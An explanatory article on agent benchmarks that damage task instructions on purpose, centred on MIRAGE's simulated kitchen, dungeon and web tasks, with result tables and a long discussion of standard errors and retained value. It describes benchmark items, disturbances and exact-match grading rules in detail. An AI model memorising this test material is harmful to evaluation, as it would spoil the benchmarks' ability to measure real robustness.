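# How Agent Benchmarks Test Robustness to Imperfect Instructions

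## What it means to damage an agent's instructions on purpose

A language-model agent is a program that lets a language model carry out a task step by step instead of only writing an answer. The model receives an observation, such as the text of a web page, and chooses an action. The software around the model, called the harness, carries out the action and returns the result as the next observation. This repeats until the task ends or the agent runs out of steps. In a coding agent, the action might be a shell command or a file edit, and each one can change something real (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Coding Agents Are Guessing*).

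Researchers compare agents using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The simplest score is the success rate, the share of tasks that the agent completes. Most agent benchmarks supply complete and correct instructions, but people who use agents often leave things out, misremember them, or pass on an outdated manual. A newer group of benchmarks therefore starts from tasks with good instructions, damages the instructions in a controlled way, and measures how much worse the agents do.

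### The goal and the guidance

*Beyond Blind Following* (Fu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) introduces MIRAGE, one of the broadest of these benchmarks. MIRAGE combines village navigation, cooking, a dungeon game and tasks on realistic websites. Every task has a goal, which the agent must achieve, and guidance, which is extra information on how to achieve it.

In the simulated kitchen, for example, the goal might be to serve a smoky-lime taco. The guidance is a recipe (grill the tortillas, chop the lettuce, pan-fry the shrimp and chicken, season them in the pan) along with a list of places: lettuce at the farm, shrimp at one of the harbors, chicken at the store. If the designers delete the list of places, the customer still wants the same taco, and the agent has to find the shrimp on its own. If they change the order to a salad, they have set a different task. Fu and colleagues write the agent's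 choice at step *t* as

*a*ₜ = π(*o*ₜ, goal, guide)

where π is the language model and *o*ₜ is the current observation. The goal stays clear and constant throughout. Only the guide, or its fit with the surroundings, gets worse.

This division is less clear in the kitchen. The scoring program accepts a dish only if its ingredients, preparation and seasoning match the recipe exactly, so the recipe partly defines success. Fu and colleagues therefore ran no cooking tasks without guidance, although they did so for navigation and the dungeon game. A destination on a map makes sense without directions, but an agent can't tell from the name "Smoky-lime taco" whether to add the paprika during cooking or afterwards.

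Other benchmarks damage the whole request, including the goal. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces a request for a precise line count of a file with either a request for a suitable summary or one that names the file but not what to produce. An agent that fails on these versions may have failed because the goal was unclear, whereas an agent that fails in MIRAGE was given the goal but could not reach it. These failures need different remedies, but a success rate alone does not distinguish them.

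### The same task, with better and worse instructions

The standard way to test how flawed instructions affect an agent is to write several sets of instructions for each task and keep everything else the same. If an agent were instead tested on fifty clear tasks and fifty different vague ones, a lower score on the vague ones would show little, because those tasks might simply be harder.

Ji and colleagues built a benchmark on maintaining software systems, with jobs such as deleting stale branches or rolling back a release. For each of 69 kinds of task, they wrote one fully explicit instruction by hand. They then produced 31 less explicit versions by mechanically substituting phrases, which gave 2,208 prompts. The files, the tools and the program that checks the outcome stay fixed within each task, so a consistent change in behavior must come from the wording.

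The same agent can, by chance, succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so Huang and colleagues ran every version of every task three times with each of 20 pairings of model and harness. With 48 tasks in seven versions each, that came to 20,160 runs.

The version with complete and correct instructions is the reference condition. The effect of the damage is the average difference between a task's damaged version and its own reference. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, put this in a formula for research agents, which search the literature and write long reports:

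Δ = average over queries of [ *S*(answer to *q*ᵣ; *q*) − *S*(answer to *q*; *q*) ]

Here *q* is the complete query, *q*ᵣ is the same query with something removed or blurred, and *S* is the score. The answers to both queries are scored against *q*. An agent can write an excellent report on the vague query and still lose points for omitting a time period or population that appeared only in the complete one. This rule is right for measuring how much an omission hurts the user. It is harsher as a test of whether the agent behaved sensibly, since the agent never saw the complete query.

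Some designers also record a no-guidance baseline, the score of an agent given only the goal. Readers need this baseline to tell how much the undamaged guidance helped, because the drop in score after damage doesn't show that.

### Four kinds of flaw in the guidance, and one outside it

Fu and colleagues sort damaged guidance into four categories.

Incomplete guidance lacks a step or fact the agent needs. Examples are the kitchen recipe without its list of places and a set of web instructions with one click missing.

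Underspecified guidance still covers the task, but too vaguely. A recipe step about boiling the "raw, chopped mushroom" becomes a step about boiling the mushroom, and the agent has to work out what state it should be in. On the web tasks, a single sentence summarizes several small actions on one page.

Incorrect guidance contains something false. For example, walking directions give a distance that is off by one tile, or a crafting recipe in the dungeon game lists components that do not make any weapon.

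Misaligned guidance does not fit the agent's situation, usually because something changed after its author wrote it. For example, directions written in summer may mention flowers when the agent is walking through snow, or a road on the route may be closed for construction. Fu and colleagues also use this label when the agent gets a recipe for a dish similar to the one ordered, as might happen when a search tool retrieves a near match.

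In most of the misaligned cases, the designers change the world and leave the instructions as they were, which makes the results harder to interpret. A closed road makes the directions wrong but also forces a detour, so part of any drop in performance may come from the harder route. The winter map avoids this problem because it changes only the scenery and leaves the best route the same. For the closed road, also testing agents with correct directions around the construction would help separate the two effects.

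The field has no settled vocabulary. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses "underspecification" for requests that lack critical information, which MIRAGE calls incomplete. Huang and colleagues use the word more broadly, to cover both ambiguity and missingness. Two benchmarks can therefore both report results on underspecified tasks after making quite different edits.

MIRAGE's categories describe how the designers made a flaw, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the categories "may blur together from the agent's perspective." Suppose an agent's guide sends it to the farm for corn, and it finds none to harvest. The guide may have named the wrong place, gone out of date when the crop failed, or left out an instruction to wait until the corn is ripe. The agent can't tell which from what it sees at the farm. A low score on misaligned guidance therefore shows that this type of edit hurt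 the agent, but not that the agent is specifically weak at recognizing outdated advice.

A fifth source of trouble is execution noise, where the recipe is right and the agent follows it, but the action goes wrong. The cook might add too much seasoning, or an ingredient might end up in an unintended state. MIRAGE includes such a condition, modeled on the mistakes of a novice chef, and classifies it as misaligned guidance. It is better to keep it separate, because the agent can only detect the problem by checking what its action did, not by reading the recipe more carefully.

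### Four ways to make up for missing information

An agent that lacks something it needs can look for it, infer it, ask for it, or do without it. The meaning of a benchmark's scores depends heavily on which of these the benchmark allows.

An agent can look for missing information by exploring its environment. When the kitchen guide leaves out where the shrimp is, the agent can visit the harbors and the store. The benchmark's designers determine how much there is to find. Pu and colleagues edit only the prompt, and they note that an agent may recover a deleted detail by, for example, listing the contents of a folder. Huang and colleagues also edit the tool descriptions and the messages the tools return, and they compare the versions to check what information remains available. The same deletion from the request can therefore hinder an agent much more in one benchmark than in another.

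Inferring means filling in a missing detail from context or general knowledge. For example, anyone who has cooked can guess that a mushroom should be raw before it is boiled. Pu and colleagues have a language model rate how critical and how guessable each detail is, and they give priority to details that are critical and hard to guess. A sound inference and a bad guess can look alike while the agent is working. Wen and colleagues found that research agents given vague queries drew less on the user's words in their searches and more on what they had learned in training. The agents' reports remained grounded in the sources they cited but answered the user's actual question less well.

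Some benchmarks supply a simulated user to answer an agent's questions, and others do not. In MIRAGE's kitchen, the agent has no action for questioning the customer. In AM-Bench, an agent can ask but gets no reply, so if it stops to wait for one, it leaves its task unfinished, even where Huang and colleagues consider the pause appropriate. They therefore record these requests separately.

Doing without a missing fact means acting in a way that does not depend on it. In an example from *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a parent asks how to limit a child's tablet use automatically but does not name the device. Claude asks which device it is, while GPT gives instructions for several devices without asking. Either response could suit the parent, depending on whether they want tailored advice or a quick answer.

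Song and colleagues profiled 18 models on 86 such tasks and found recognizable habits. Most GPT and Claude models tend to state the assumptions they make, while Qwen's and Google's models more often fill the gap without mentioning it. A model that readily asks questions will score better on a benchmark where a simulated user answers than on one where nobody does, even though its ability to do the work is the same. Rankings may not carry over between a test that blocks one of the four routes and a test that leaves it open, because the two measure different skills.

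### Why the damaged task should still have a solution

If the damage makes a task impossible, every agent fails, even one that rightly stops and reports the problem, so the score doesn't measure how well any of them handles imperfect instructions. Fu and colleagues therefore design their tasks so that an agent can still succeed after the damage.

In the dungeon game, the generator first picks the final enemy and then a weapon that works against it. It spreads the materials for that weapon over the levels and sets the player's starting health to match the damage expected under a good plan, so a solution exists before anyone alters the guidance. When the designers also alter the world, a further check keeps the task solvable. If a construction site cuts off every route to the destination, the program moves the site or generates a new map. If a crop vanishes from the farm, another location always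 stocks it. The web tasks come from 450 that people had already completed.

MIRAGE guarantees that its tasks have solutions, but the tasks can still be difficult. Five people tried a sample of them, and in the dungeon game they succeeded only 61 percent of the time with perfect guidance. This trial is too small to establish whether an agent could reasonably be expected to find the solutions from the available clues within the step limit.

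Benchmarks aim for different guarantees. Pu and colleagues choose tasks on which agents do reasonably well with full instructions, then look for deletions after which every trial fails. They call these deletions outcome-critical and infer that the agent needs the missing detail to succeed. The task can then be solved only if the agent can get that detail, and in their setup the main way to get it is to ask. They also had to discard some deletions that left a valid but different request. For example, removing the age range from "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" leaves "Find me all users," and an agent that returns the full list has followed the prompt correctly.

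### Early history

Some of the methods behind these tests predate current agents. *ALFRED* (2019), a dataset of household tasks in simulated rooms, contains about 25,000 written directives along with expert demonstrations. It paired high-level goals with step-by-step instructions, all meant to be correct, which let researchers compare models that received only the goal with models that received only the steps. *Mind the Error! Detection and Localization of Instruction Errors in Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Taioli, Rosa and colleagues, 2024) added errors on purpose to correct walking directions for indoor scenes, swapping left for right, one room for a neighboring one, or one object for another found nearby. For a leading navigation model of the time, a wrong direction cut the success rate by about 19 percent in relative terms, a wrong object by 8 percent and a wrong room by 7 percent.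 All three kinds of error together cut it by 31 percent. The paper's error detector also flagged 25 of the 1,839 episodes in the original, supposedly correct set, and a manual check confirmed mistakes in eight of them, so the original instructions used for comparison need checking too. A follow-up, *I2EDL* (2024), let the agent question the user about a suspected error during the walk.

Research on software tools began testing whether models ask clarifying questions at about the same time. For *Learning to Ask*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024) had ten volunteers write 1,000 requests for 100 online services, then sorted the faulty ones. Of these, 56 percent lacked key information, such as the time for an alarm. Another 17 percent contained errors, 15 percent asked for something the tools could not do, and 11 percent could refer to more than one thing. Because the volunteers wrote on assignment,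 these shares are only a rough guide to the faults in real requests. The researchers then put the same kinds of faults into 200 clean requests to make a benchmark, NoisyToolBench. It scores whether a model asks the question that would clear up the fault and whether it then uses the right tool.

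## A simulated kitchen with flawed recipes

In MIRAGE's cooking task, the agent plays a chef who has to prepare and serve what a customer ordered. It cooks in a restaurant, where the fridge and cabinet hold some of the ingredients, and gets the rest from a farm, a store and several harbors. The agent works entirely from text. When it arrives somewhere, it reads a description of what is there. After any other action, it reads what happened, for example that the shrimp is now in the pan and needs three time steps to cook.

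### The rules of the kitchen

The agent has nine actions. It can go to a place, harvest a crop, fish for a type of seafood, buy a product, put an ingredient into a cooking tool, chop something, wait for one time step, move food from a tool to a plate, and serve the plate. Food keeps cooking while the agent does other things, so an efficient agent chops the lettuce while the shrimp fries. Some actions can fail even when the guide is intact. The agent can't enter a harbor that is in use. Fishing is random, so the agent may catch nothing or the wrong kind of seafood.

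A program creates each order from five dish templates: sushi, fried rice, salad, baked seafood and taco. It samples one or more templates and fills in the details, such as whether a taco contains shrimp or beef. It also picks a flavor profile with up to four seasonings. The pool has six crops, 22 kinds of seafood, five meats, 16 products that only the store sells and 26 seasonings, so orders vary a lot even with only five templates. The program then places the ingredients in roughly sensible locations, with most seafood at the harbors and some at the store.

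When the agent serves a dish, another program compares it with the recipe and accepts it only if it meets three conditions:

- It contains every required ingredient and nothing extra.
- Each ingredient is in the right state, such as chopped and boiled.
- It contains every required seasoning and no others, and the agent added each one at the right time. Some seasonings must go in while the food is cooking, and others only once it is on the plate.

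A taco with one wrong seasoning therefore fails, just as an empty plate does. The agent succeeds on an order of several dishes only if every dish passes.

### A complete guide to one taco

For the smoky-lime taco, the complete guide contains the following:

- Ingredients: tortillas, lettuce, shrimp and chicken, all raw.
- Seasonings for use during cooking: olive oil, lime juice, paprika and cumin.
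- Steps: grill the raw tortillas and chop the raw lettuce. Fry the raw shrimp and the raw chicken in a pan, and add the four seasonings there. When everything has finished cooking, put it all on one plate.
- Places: lettuce at the farm, shrimp at harbor 2, and chicken, paprika and cumin at the store.

The list of places omits the tortillas, olive oil and lime juice because they are already in the kitchen. The whole job takes roughly 20 actions if the fishing goes well: four trips, five pickups, and then the cooking, plating and serving.

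### Seven disturbances

Fu and colleagues describe seven ways to disturb such an order. The first three change what the agent reads, and the other four change the kitchen or what happens in it.

When locations are missing, the agent gets the full recipe but no list of places. It can still find everything by exploring, because the text shows what each place contains when the agent arrives. In the taco order, the agent would have visited the farm, a harbor and the store anyway, so it mainly loses the number of the harbor with the shrimp.

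Abstracted steps replace detailed operations and ingredient states with broader wording. The instruction to fry the raw shrimp and raw chicken might become "cook the shrimp and chicken." A cook would assume most of the missing details, and the order of the steps helps fill them in.

With a similar recipe, the agent gets the recipe for a neighboring dish instead of the right one. For the smoky-lime taco, that could be a beef taco with a spicy citrus flavor. Fu and colleagues write that key information such as ingredients, seasonings and preparation states "is still included," while the step-by-step instructions are missing. They don't say which dish this information describes, but it is presumably the one the customer ordered. Otherwise the agent couldn't know which four seasonings the checking program requires, yet the best model got 88 percent of these orders exactly right. If this reading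 is correct, the agent can solve the task by applying the neighboring recipe's method to the ingredients of the ordered dish.

In the crop disappearance condition, the guide is intact, but the farm's lettuce is unavailable because animals or bad weather destroyed it or because it isn't ripe. The text at the farm describes the problem, and the agent can then get the crop elsewhere.

Storage loss affects the restaurant's own supplies. While the agent is away, for example, the tortillas in the fridge may spoil or someone may use them up. The agent can notice that an item is missing when it returns or when it reaches for the item, but it learns that food has spoiled only when it tries to use it. It then needs a replacement. The designers' solvability check also covers missing items.

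The kitchen simulates execution noise through novice execution errors. In the taco order, for example, too much paprika might go into the pan. The agent has to notice the error from the text that follows the action, then repair the dish.

The last disturbance is limited tools. The order is for several servings, but the guide describes only one, and the kitchen has only a few pans and boards. In one example kitchen, two pans hold four items each, while two grills and a cutting board hold one item each. An agent making three tacos there has to grill the tortillas in two rounds. The kitchen description lists the tools and their capacities, so the agent has the information it needs to plan a schedule.

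Two of these conditions fit poorly in the categories that Fu and colleagues assign them. They classify the similar recipe as misaligned guidance, although it changes the guide and not the kitchen. They also classify limited tools as incorrect guidance, although the one-serving recipe contains nothing false. Their results table has no row for limited tools, so the published evidence covers six disturbances.

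### How five models did

Fu and colleagues tested two small OpenAI models (GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini), Meta's Llama-3-70B, and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. All five used ReAct, in which a model alternates between writing a thought and taking an action. Each model saw one worked example and got a single attempt at each order. The table gives success rates in percent, with standard errors. The last column is the average change across the five models, calculated from the other columns.

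| Condition | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen3-235B | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete guide | 98 ± 2.0 | 66 ± 6.8 | 88 ± 5.0 | 78 ± 2.9 | 93 ± 2.1 | |
| Missing locations | 96 ± 2.4 | 48 ± 9.7 | 88 ± 2.9 | 76 ± 2.7 | 94 ± 2.2 | −4 |
| Abstracted steps | 94 ± 2.4 | 48 ± 8.6 | 79 ± 3.5 | 77 ± 4.2 | 90 ± 3.0 | −7 |
| Similar recipe | 88 ± 2.0 | 30 ± 7.1 | 46 ± 3.4 | 56 ± 4.8 | 76 ± 3.7 | −25 |
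| Crop disappearance | 92 ± 4.9 | 42 ± 7.3 | 46 ± 5.2 | 42 ± 6.3 | 60 ± 3.0 | −28 |
| Storage loss | 96 ± 2.4 | 60 ± 7.1 | 52 ± 3.6 | 43 ± 3.7 | 70 ± 3.0 | −20 |
| Novice errors | 88 ± 5.8 | 40 ± 8.9 | 43 ± 2.6 | 21 ± 4.1 | 81 ± 4.8 | −30 |

Removing the list of places barely lowered the scores of four of the five models, probably because searching is easy in this kitchen. There are only a few places, visiting one takes a single action, and the agent can see at once whether it's in the right one. A wrong guess wastes a couple of steps but doesn't spoil anything. Fu and colleagues credit the models' broad background knowledge for their good scores with incomplete and underspecified guidance. That surely helps too, since an agent with such knowledge can guess that a harbor is the place to look for shrimp.

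All five models scored at least ten points lower when given a similar but wrong recipe, and Qwen3-14B scored 42 points lower. The exact-match check causes these drops because one leftover ingredient or seasoning from the wrong recipe is enough to fail the order, even when the two dishes share most of their preparation, as a beef taco and a shrimp taco do. The mistake is also hard to notice. An agent at the wrong harbor reads that there is no shrimp, but one that adds the wrong spice to a pan reads only that the spice is now in the pan.

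A clear warning from the environment isn't always enough, however. When a crop disappears, the agent reads at the farm that it can't harvest that crop, and it only has to look elsewhere. Qwen3-235B completed 94 percent of orders with no list, when it had to search for everything, but only 60 percent with an outdated list, which should have been easier. Qwen3-14B fell from 88 to 46 percent and Llama-3-70B from 76 to 42. These models could evidently search, but they often didn't when the guide had already given them an answer.

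Fu and colleagues describe one such failure in detail. The agent finds unripe corn at the farm, then sees raw corn for sale at the store. It declines to buy any, reasoning that the corn is "needed from the farm instead of the store according to the guide," and decides to start on the other ingredients while the corn ripens. The wording about ripening may have encouraged this, because waiting for an unripe crop is reasonable if there is time.

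Newer models show a related weakness. *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) compares written workflows that stop partway through a task with workflows that are identical up to that point but continue with bad advice. In ten of twelve pairings of a frontier model and a task, the model did worse with the bad advice than without it.

Novice errors produced the largest drop in the table, from 78 to 21 percent for Llama-3-70B. They hurt Qwen3-235B much less, even though that model did badly when crops disappeared. The order of difficulty therefore differs between models, and a category average can hide this. Llama-3-70B's overall score of 40 percent for misaligned cooking guidance combines 56 percent with a similar recipe, 42 and 43 percent with missing crops and lost supplies, and 21 percent with novice errors. Without the similar recipe, which arguably belongs in another category, the average would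 be about 35 percent.

In the regular cooking task, the agent has nobody to ask, but in a side experiment Fu and colleagues let it question a customer played by GPT-4o-mini. The customer might say only "I want sushi" when several sushi recipes were available. Agents completed 37 percent of these ambiguous orders, compared with 64 percent of clear ones. The rate for ambiguous orders rose to 54 percent when the agents' worked example showed a chef asking the customer, which suggests that being able to ask was of limited help without a demonstration.

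### How to read the standard errors

Each score comes from a limited number of orders, so another batch would have given a somewhat different score. The number after the ± sign is the standard error, which estimates the typical size of this variation. Fu and colleagues report using ten groups of ten orders for each condition. They calculate the success rate in each group and derive the standard error from how much these rates differ. If the rates are close together, the overall score is probably near what a much larger test would give.

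*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the tasks in a benchmark as a random sample from a huge pool of possible tasks, and the goal is to estimate how the model would do on the whole pool. The range within 1.96 standard errors of the score is a 95 percent confidence interval, which means that if researchers drew many such samples and calculated a range from each, about 95 percent of the ranges would contain the true value. Qwen3-14B scored 88 percent with a complete guide, with a standard error of 5.0, so its range is about 78 to 98 percent.

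To judge a drop, a reader needs the standard error of the difference between two scores. If the two samples are independent, it is

SE(difference) = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

GPT-4o-mini's success rate, for example, fell from 66 ± 6.8 to 48 ± 9.7 percent without the list of places. The formula gives a standard error of √(6.8² + 9.7²), or about 11.8 points, for the difference, so the 18-point drop is about 1.5 standard errors. Researchers usually require at least 1.96 before they call a difference statistically significant, because chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 5 percent of the time. The drop could be real, but the two scores aren't enough to establish that.

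Qwen3-14B, by contrast, fell from 88 ± 5.0 to 46 ± 3.4 with a similar recipe. This 42-point drop is nearly seven times its standard error of about 6.0 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

GPT-4.1-mini lost ten points with a similar recipe and ten with novice errors, but the evidence for the first drop is stronger. The first drop is about 3.5 standard errors and the second about 1.6, because scores varied much more between groups of orders under novice errors.

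By the same calculation, none of the table's ten comparisons for missing locations and abstracted steps reaches the conventional threshold for significance, while all five drops with a similar recipe exceed three standard errors. This agreement across models is stronger evidence than any one comparison, because a table with 30 comparisons would contain one or two "significant" differences by chance even if no disturbance had any effect.

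The formula for independent samples is cautious. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls it correct but "unnecessarily weak" when two sets of results come from the same questions. Some orders are hard with any guide, and comparing each order with its own damaged version removes that shared difficulty from the calculation. Miller gives the formula for this paired comparison:

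SE(paired difference) = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × SE₁ × SE₂ × *r*)

where *r* is the correlation between the two sets of scores. Suppose that GPT-4o-mini faced the same orders with and without the list of places, and that its scores in the two conditions had a correlation of 0.5. The standard error of the difference would then shrink from 11.8 to 8.6 points, and the same 18-point drop would just pass the threshold at 2.1 standard errors. The published table doesn't include the correlation, so a reader can't make this calculation for the real data.

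The gain from pairing can be large. Wang gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, with models that solve about half of them. In an unpaired comparison, two models must differ by about 11 percentage points for the difference to be significant. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated attempts lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Repeated attempts help because a language model can give different answers to the same question. Wang separates this prediction noise from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Running each order several times would reduce prediction noise but not data noise. Fu and colleagues instead ran each order once and set the models' temperature, which controls the randomness of their output, to zero, though fishing still involves chance. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. A model that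 would solve one task 60 percent of the time and another 40 percent may then always solve the first and never the second. This moves the randomness into the differences between tasks, where repetition can't average it out.

The standard errors in the kitchen table are rough estimates. Qwen3-14B scored 88 percent both with and without the list of places, but the standard error was 5.0 in one condition and 2.9 in the other. The table's caption lists 100 orders for each condition, but all 14 cooking scores of the two GPT models are even percentages, as they would be with 50 orders. Their standard errors also fit five groups of ten orders better than ten groups. If these models had only 50 orders per condition, their results are less reliable than they would be with 100, because five groups are very few for estimating how much groups vary.

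### When the harness or the ceiling shapes the result

The finding that missing locations are nearly harmless depends partly on the harness. Fu and colleagues also ran GPT-4.1-mini with Plan-and-Solve, in which a planner proposes one intermediate goal at a time and a separate ReAct agent has up to 12 steps to achieve it. With a complete guide, this setup completed only 72 percent of orders, compared with 98 percent for plain ReAct. Removing the list of places reduced that to 50 percent, a drop of about 2.4 standard errors. A similar recipe reduced it only to 63 percent, a drop that could be due to chance.

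After the harness changed, the same model in the same kitchen had more trouble with the missing list than with the wrong recipe. An open-ended search may fit badly into short, planned steps, although Fu and colleagues don't test that explanation. The table above isn't a reliable ranking of which flaws are worst for agents in general.

Letting the agent try again made less difference. Reflexion gives the agent up to three attempts and has it write down lessons after each failure. This raised GPT-4.1-mini's score from 88 to 94 percent with a similar recipe and from 88 to 92 percent with novice errors. The score stayed at 92 percent when crops disappeared. Plain ReAct already did so well that there was little room for improvement.

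That lack of room is a ceiling effect, which occurs when a model gets nearly everything right and the test can no longer separate conditions that differ in difficulty. GPT-4.1-mini scored between 88 and 98 percent on every row, so the table shows little about which flaws lower its score or how it would handle a harder order. Even a model that never fails these orders could depend heavily on a good guide in a larger kitchen. The ceiling is specific to the cooking task, since GPT-4.1-mini completed only 70 percent of dungeon games with perfect guidance.

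At the other end, GPT-4o-mini failed a third of its orders even with a complete guide, so some of its failures under damaged guidance must come from ordinary trouble with the kitchen, such as poor timing. With a similar recipe, its success rate fell 36 points, compared with 42 for Qwen3-14B. GPT-4o-mini looks more robust by that measure, but it lost more than half of its successes, while Qwen3-14B lost a little less than half.

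Fu and colleagues expect the current tasks to become too easy for models. Because a program generates every order, the team can make the tasks harder by requiring several dishes, restricting the tools or using more complex recipes. Limited tools, the only disturbance without published results, would be a natural place to start.

### Five human cooks

In the five-person trial of MIRAGE, participants oddly completed more kitchen orders with some kinds of flawed guidance than with perfect guidance. They completed 89 percent of orders with perfect guidance, 78 percent with incomplete guidance, and all of them with underspecified or misaligned guidance.

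Fu and colleagues suggest that flawed guidance may make people more attentive. That is possible, but there were probably too few attempts for the difference to need an explanation. Scores of 89 and 78 percent match eight and seven successes out of nine attempts. If each condition had about nine attempts, a single failed dish separated perfect guidance from a score of 100 percent. Practice could also explain the difference if participants used the flawed guides after learning their way around the kitchen.

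The trial shows that people could finish orders with flawed guides, so those orders were not impossible. It can't show that people are generally more robust than agents in this kitchen. With incomplete guidance, GPT-4.1-mini completed 96 percent of orders, well above the human score.

### Newer models

All five models tested in the kitchen date from 2024 or 2025, and nobody appears to have published results for newer ones. GPT-4.1-mini already scored close to the maximum, so current frontier models would probably complete nearly all of the standard orders. The old scores are therefore a poor guide to what agents can do now, but they still show that different flaws can lower performance by very different amounts in the same setting.

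The closest recent evidence comes from office and software tasks. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested ten newer models on 25 tasks from each of two existing benchmarks. APEX-Agents covers professional work in banking, consulting and corporate law, and Toolathlon covers long tasks across several software applications. They made 12 damaged versions of each task by removing information, adding irrelevant material or introducing errors in the user's request, the written procedures, the earlier context or the tool descriptions.

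All ten models did worse on the damaged versions of both benchmarks. On average, they lost 21.8 percent of their original score on APEX-Agents and 26.4 percent on Toolathlon. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol lost 5.7 percent on APEX-Agents and 12.6 percent on Toolathlon, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 lost 15.8 and 11.6 percent. Even DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which had the highest score on the undamaged APEX-Agents tasks at 88.0, fell to 47.0 on the damaged ones.

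A success rate of 32 percent on 25 tasks has a standard error of about nine points, so Claude Opus 5's drop from 32.0 to 28.3 on Toolathlon is weak evidence by itself. But every model scored lower on both benchmarks, and some drops were larger, which together suggest that newer models remain vulnerable.

Removing information from the user's request was the most harmful change on Toolathlon, at least for the five models with detailed results on both benchmarks. In the kitchen, removing information was nearly harmless. The difference is probably in how an agent can recover what is missing. A chef without a list of places can walk to the store and look at the shelves. When Xu and colleagues removed a fact that the agent needed, the agent often had to ask a simulated user for it to finish the task correctly.

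## When wrong guidance is worse than none

For MIRAGE's village, dungeon and web tasks, Fu and colleagues also tested agents that had a goal but no guidance, so readers can calculate how much of a good guide's benefit remained after the guide was damaged. They didn't test the kitchen tasks without a recipe, so those results can't show whether a bad recipe is better or worse than none.

Retained value expresses this as a share:

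retained value = (damaged score − no-guidance score) / (reference score − no-guidance score)

A guide with a retained value of 100 percent helps as much after the damage as before. At 0 percent, the agent would have done just as well without the guide, and at a negative value, the agent would have done better without it. Fu and colleagues don't calculate retained value, but they publish the three scores needed to do so.

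### One missing step on a website

MIRAGE runs its web tasks on WebArena, a set of working websites for testing agents. It uses four of them: a Reddit forum, an online shop, a store's administration pages, and GitLab, a service for hosting code. The guides come from people who completed the tasks, and they list every action in order, down to the name of the link to click. The agent in these tests was GPT-4o.

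On the Reddit tasks, it succeeded 86.67 percent of the time with the full guide, 37.14 percent when the guide lacked one randomly chosen step, and 11.43 percent with no guide:

(37.14 − 11.43) / (86.67 − 11.43) ≈ 34%

Losing one step therefore removed about two thirds of the guide's benefit. On the store's administration pages, the same change lowered the success rate from 43.75 to 18.75 percent. That drop is half as large as the one on Reddit, but GPT-4o completed 15.18 percent of the administration tasks with no guide, so the damaged guide kept only 13 percent of the full guide's benefit. Out of 112 tasks, GPT-4o completed 49 with the full guide, 21 with the damaged one and 17 with none. The difference of four tasks between the damaged guide and no guide is less than one standard error, so the damaged guide may not have helped at all.

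The table gives the success rates with and without the full guide, followed by the retained value of each damaged version, all in percent.

| Site | Success, full guide | Success, no guide | One step missing | Steps reworded | Steps merged | Labels changed | Page updates delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 87 | 11 | 34 | 32 | 39 | 59 | 32 |
| Shop | 62 | 32 | 22 | 41 | 36 | 71 | 17 |
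| Store administration | 44 | 15 | 13 | 31 | 13 | 72 | 13 |
| GitLab | 57 | 26 | 33 | 40 | 30 | 47 | 13 |

Changed labels did the least harm on every site. If the guide mentions a link called "All Orders" and the page has one called "Orders," the agent can usually match the two. A missing step is harder to repair, probably because the next link is on a page that only the missing click would have opened. When half the steps were missing, GPT-4o sometimes did worse on Reddit than with no guide.

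Delayed updates don't change the guide. The agent's click works, but the new page appears only two to five steps later, so this column reflects execution more than guidance.

The reworded guides have a design problem because they change both the format and the level of detail. The original guides use a format close to the agent's own commands, and each entry identifies the exact element to click or type into. A language model turned these entries into short, less detailed phrases such as "navigate to page with orders." GPT-4o's fall on Reddit from 86.67 to 35.23 percent could come from either change. Testing a version in ordinary sentences that kept all the detail would separate the two effects.

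### A wrong recipe in the dungeon

The dungeon game has six levels. The agent gathers materials on three of them, fights enemies on another, can buy things in a shop, and meets a boss at the end. Every boss has an element, which determines how well different weapons work against it. An electric weapon, for example, does double damage to a water boss and none to an earth boss. The agent must craft a suitable weapon from exactly the right materials and can carry only a limited number of items. The full guide lists what to collect on each level and where to find it.

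In one damaged version, the crafting recipe omits a component or includes a wrong one. GPT-4.1-mini won 70 percent of games with the full guide, 12 percent with the wrong recipe and 16 percent with no guide:

(12 − 16) / (70 − 16) ≈ −7%

This failure is more informative than most because the agent could discover the error at any time with a single command that lists all the true recipes. The dungeon itself is also no harder than before, whereas a closed road in the village can force a longer route.

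An agent without a guide has an obvious reason to look up the recipes, but one that already has a recipe may see no need to. By the time its crafting attempt fails, it may have left a necessary material on an earlier level. This could explain why a mostly correct guide was no better than no guide, although Fu and colleagues don't report how often agents looked up recipes.

The other four models did better with the wrong recipe than with no guide. GPT-4o-mini kept 17 percent of the benefit, Qwen3-235B 30 percent, Qwen3-14B 41 percent and Llama-3-70B 50 percent. Llama-3-70B never won without a guide or with just a correct list of materials for the whole dungeon, so the detailed guide helped it more despite the error. GPT-4.1-mini kept 48 percent of the benefit with that list, far more than with the wrong recipe.

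Even for GPT-4.1-mini, the evidence that the wrong recipe was worse than none is weak. The four-point gap is less than half its standard error of about ten points. The evidence that the benefit was lost is much stronger, since the drop from 70 to 12 percent is about three standard errors.

The standard errors themselves raise a question. Fu and colleagues report 70 ± 18.2 percent for GPT-4.1-mini with the full guide, and they describe ten groups of ten games for each condition. A group's success rate can't be below 0 or above 100 percent. With an average of 70, the rates vary most if seven groups win every game and three lose every game. The standard error is then

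√[(7 × 30² + 3 × 70²) / 9] / √10 ≈ 15.3

so ten groups can't produce 18.2. Five groups can, because their maximum is 20.0. GPT-4.1-mini's scores in the kitchen also looked like the product of 50 orders instead of 100, and all its scores in the village and the dungeon are even numbers too, as they would be with 50 tasks.

If the 50 games were independent, the standard error would be only about 6.5 points. For it to be this large, nearly all the games in some groups must have been wins, and very few in others, so the games within a group probably had something in common. If so, the effective sample size is closer to five than to 50.

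### Directions through a village

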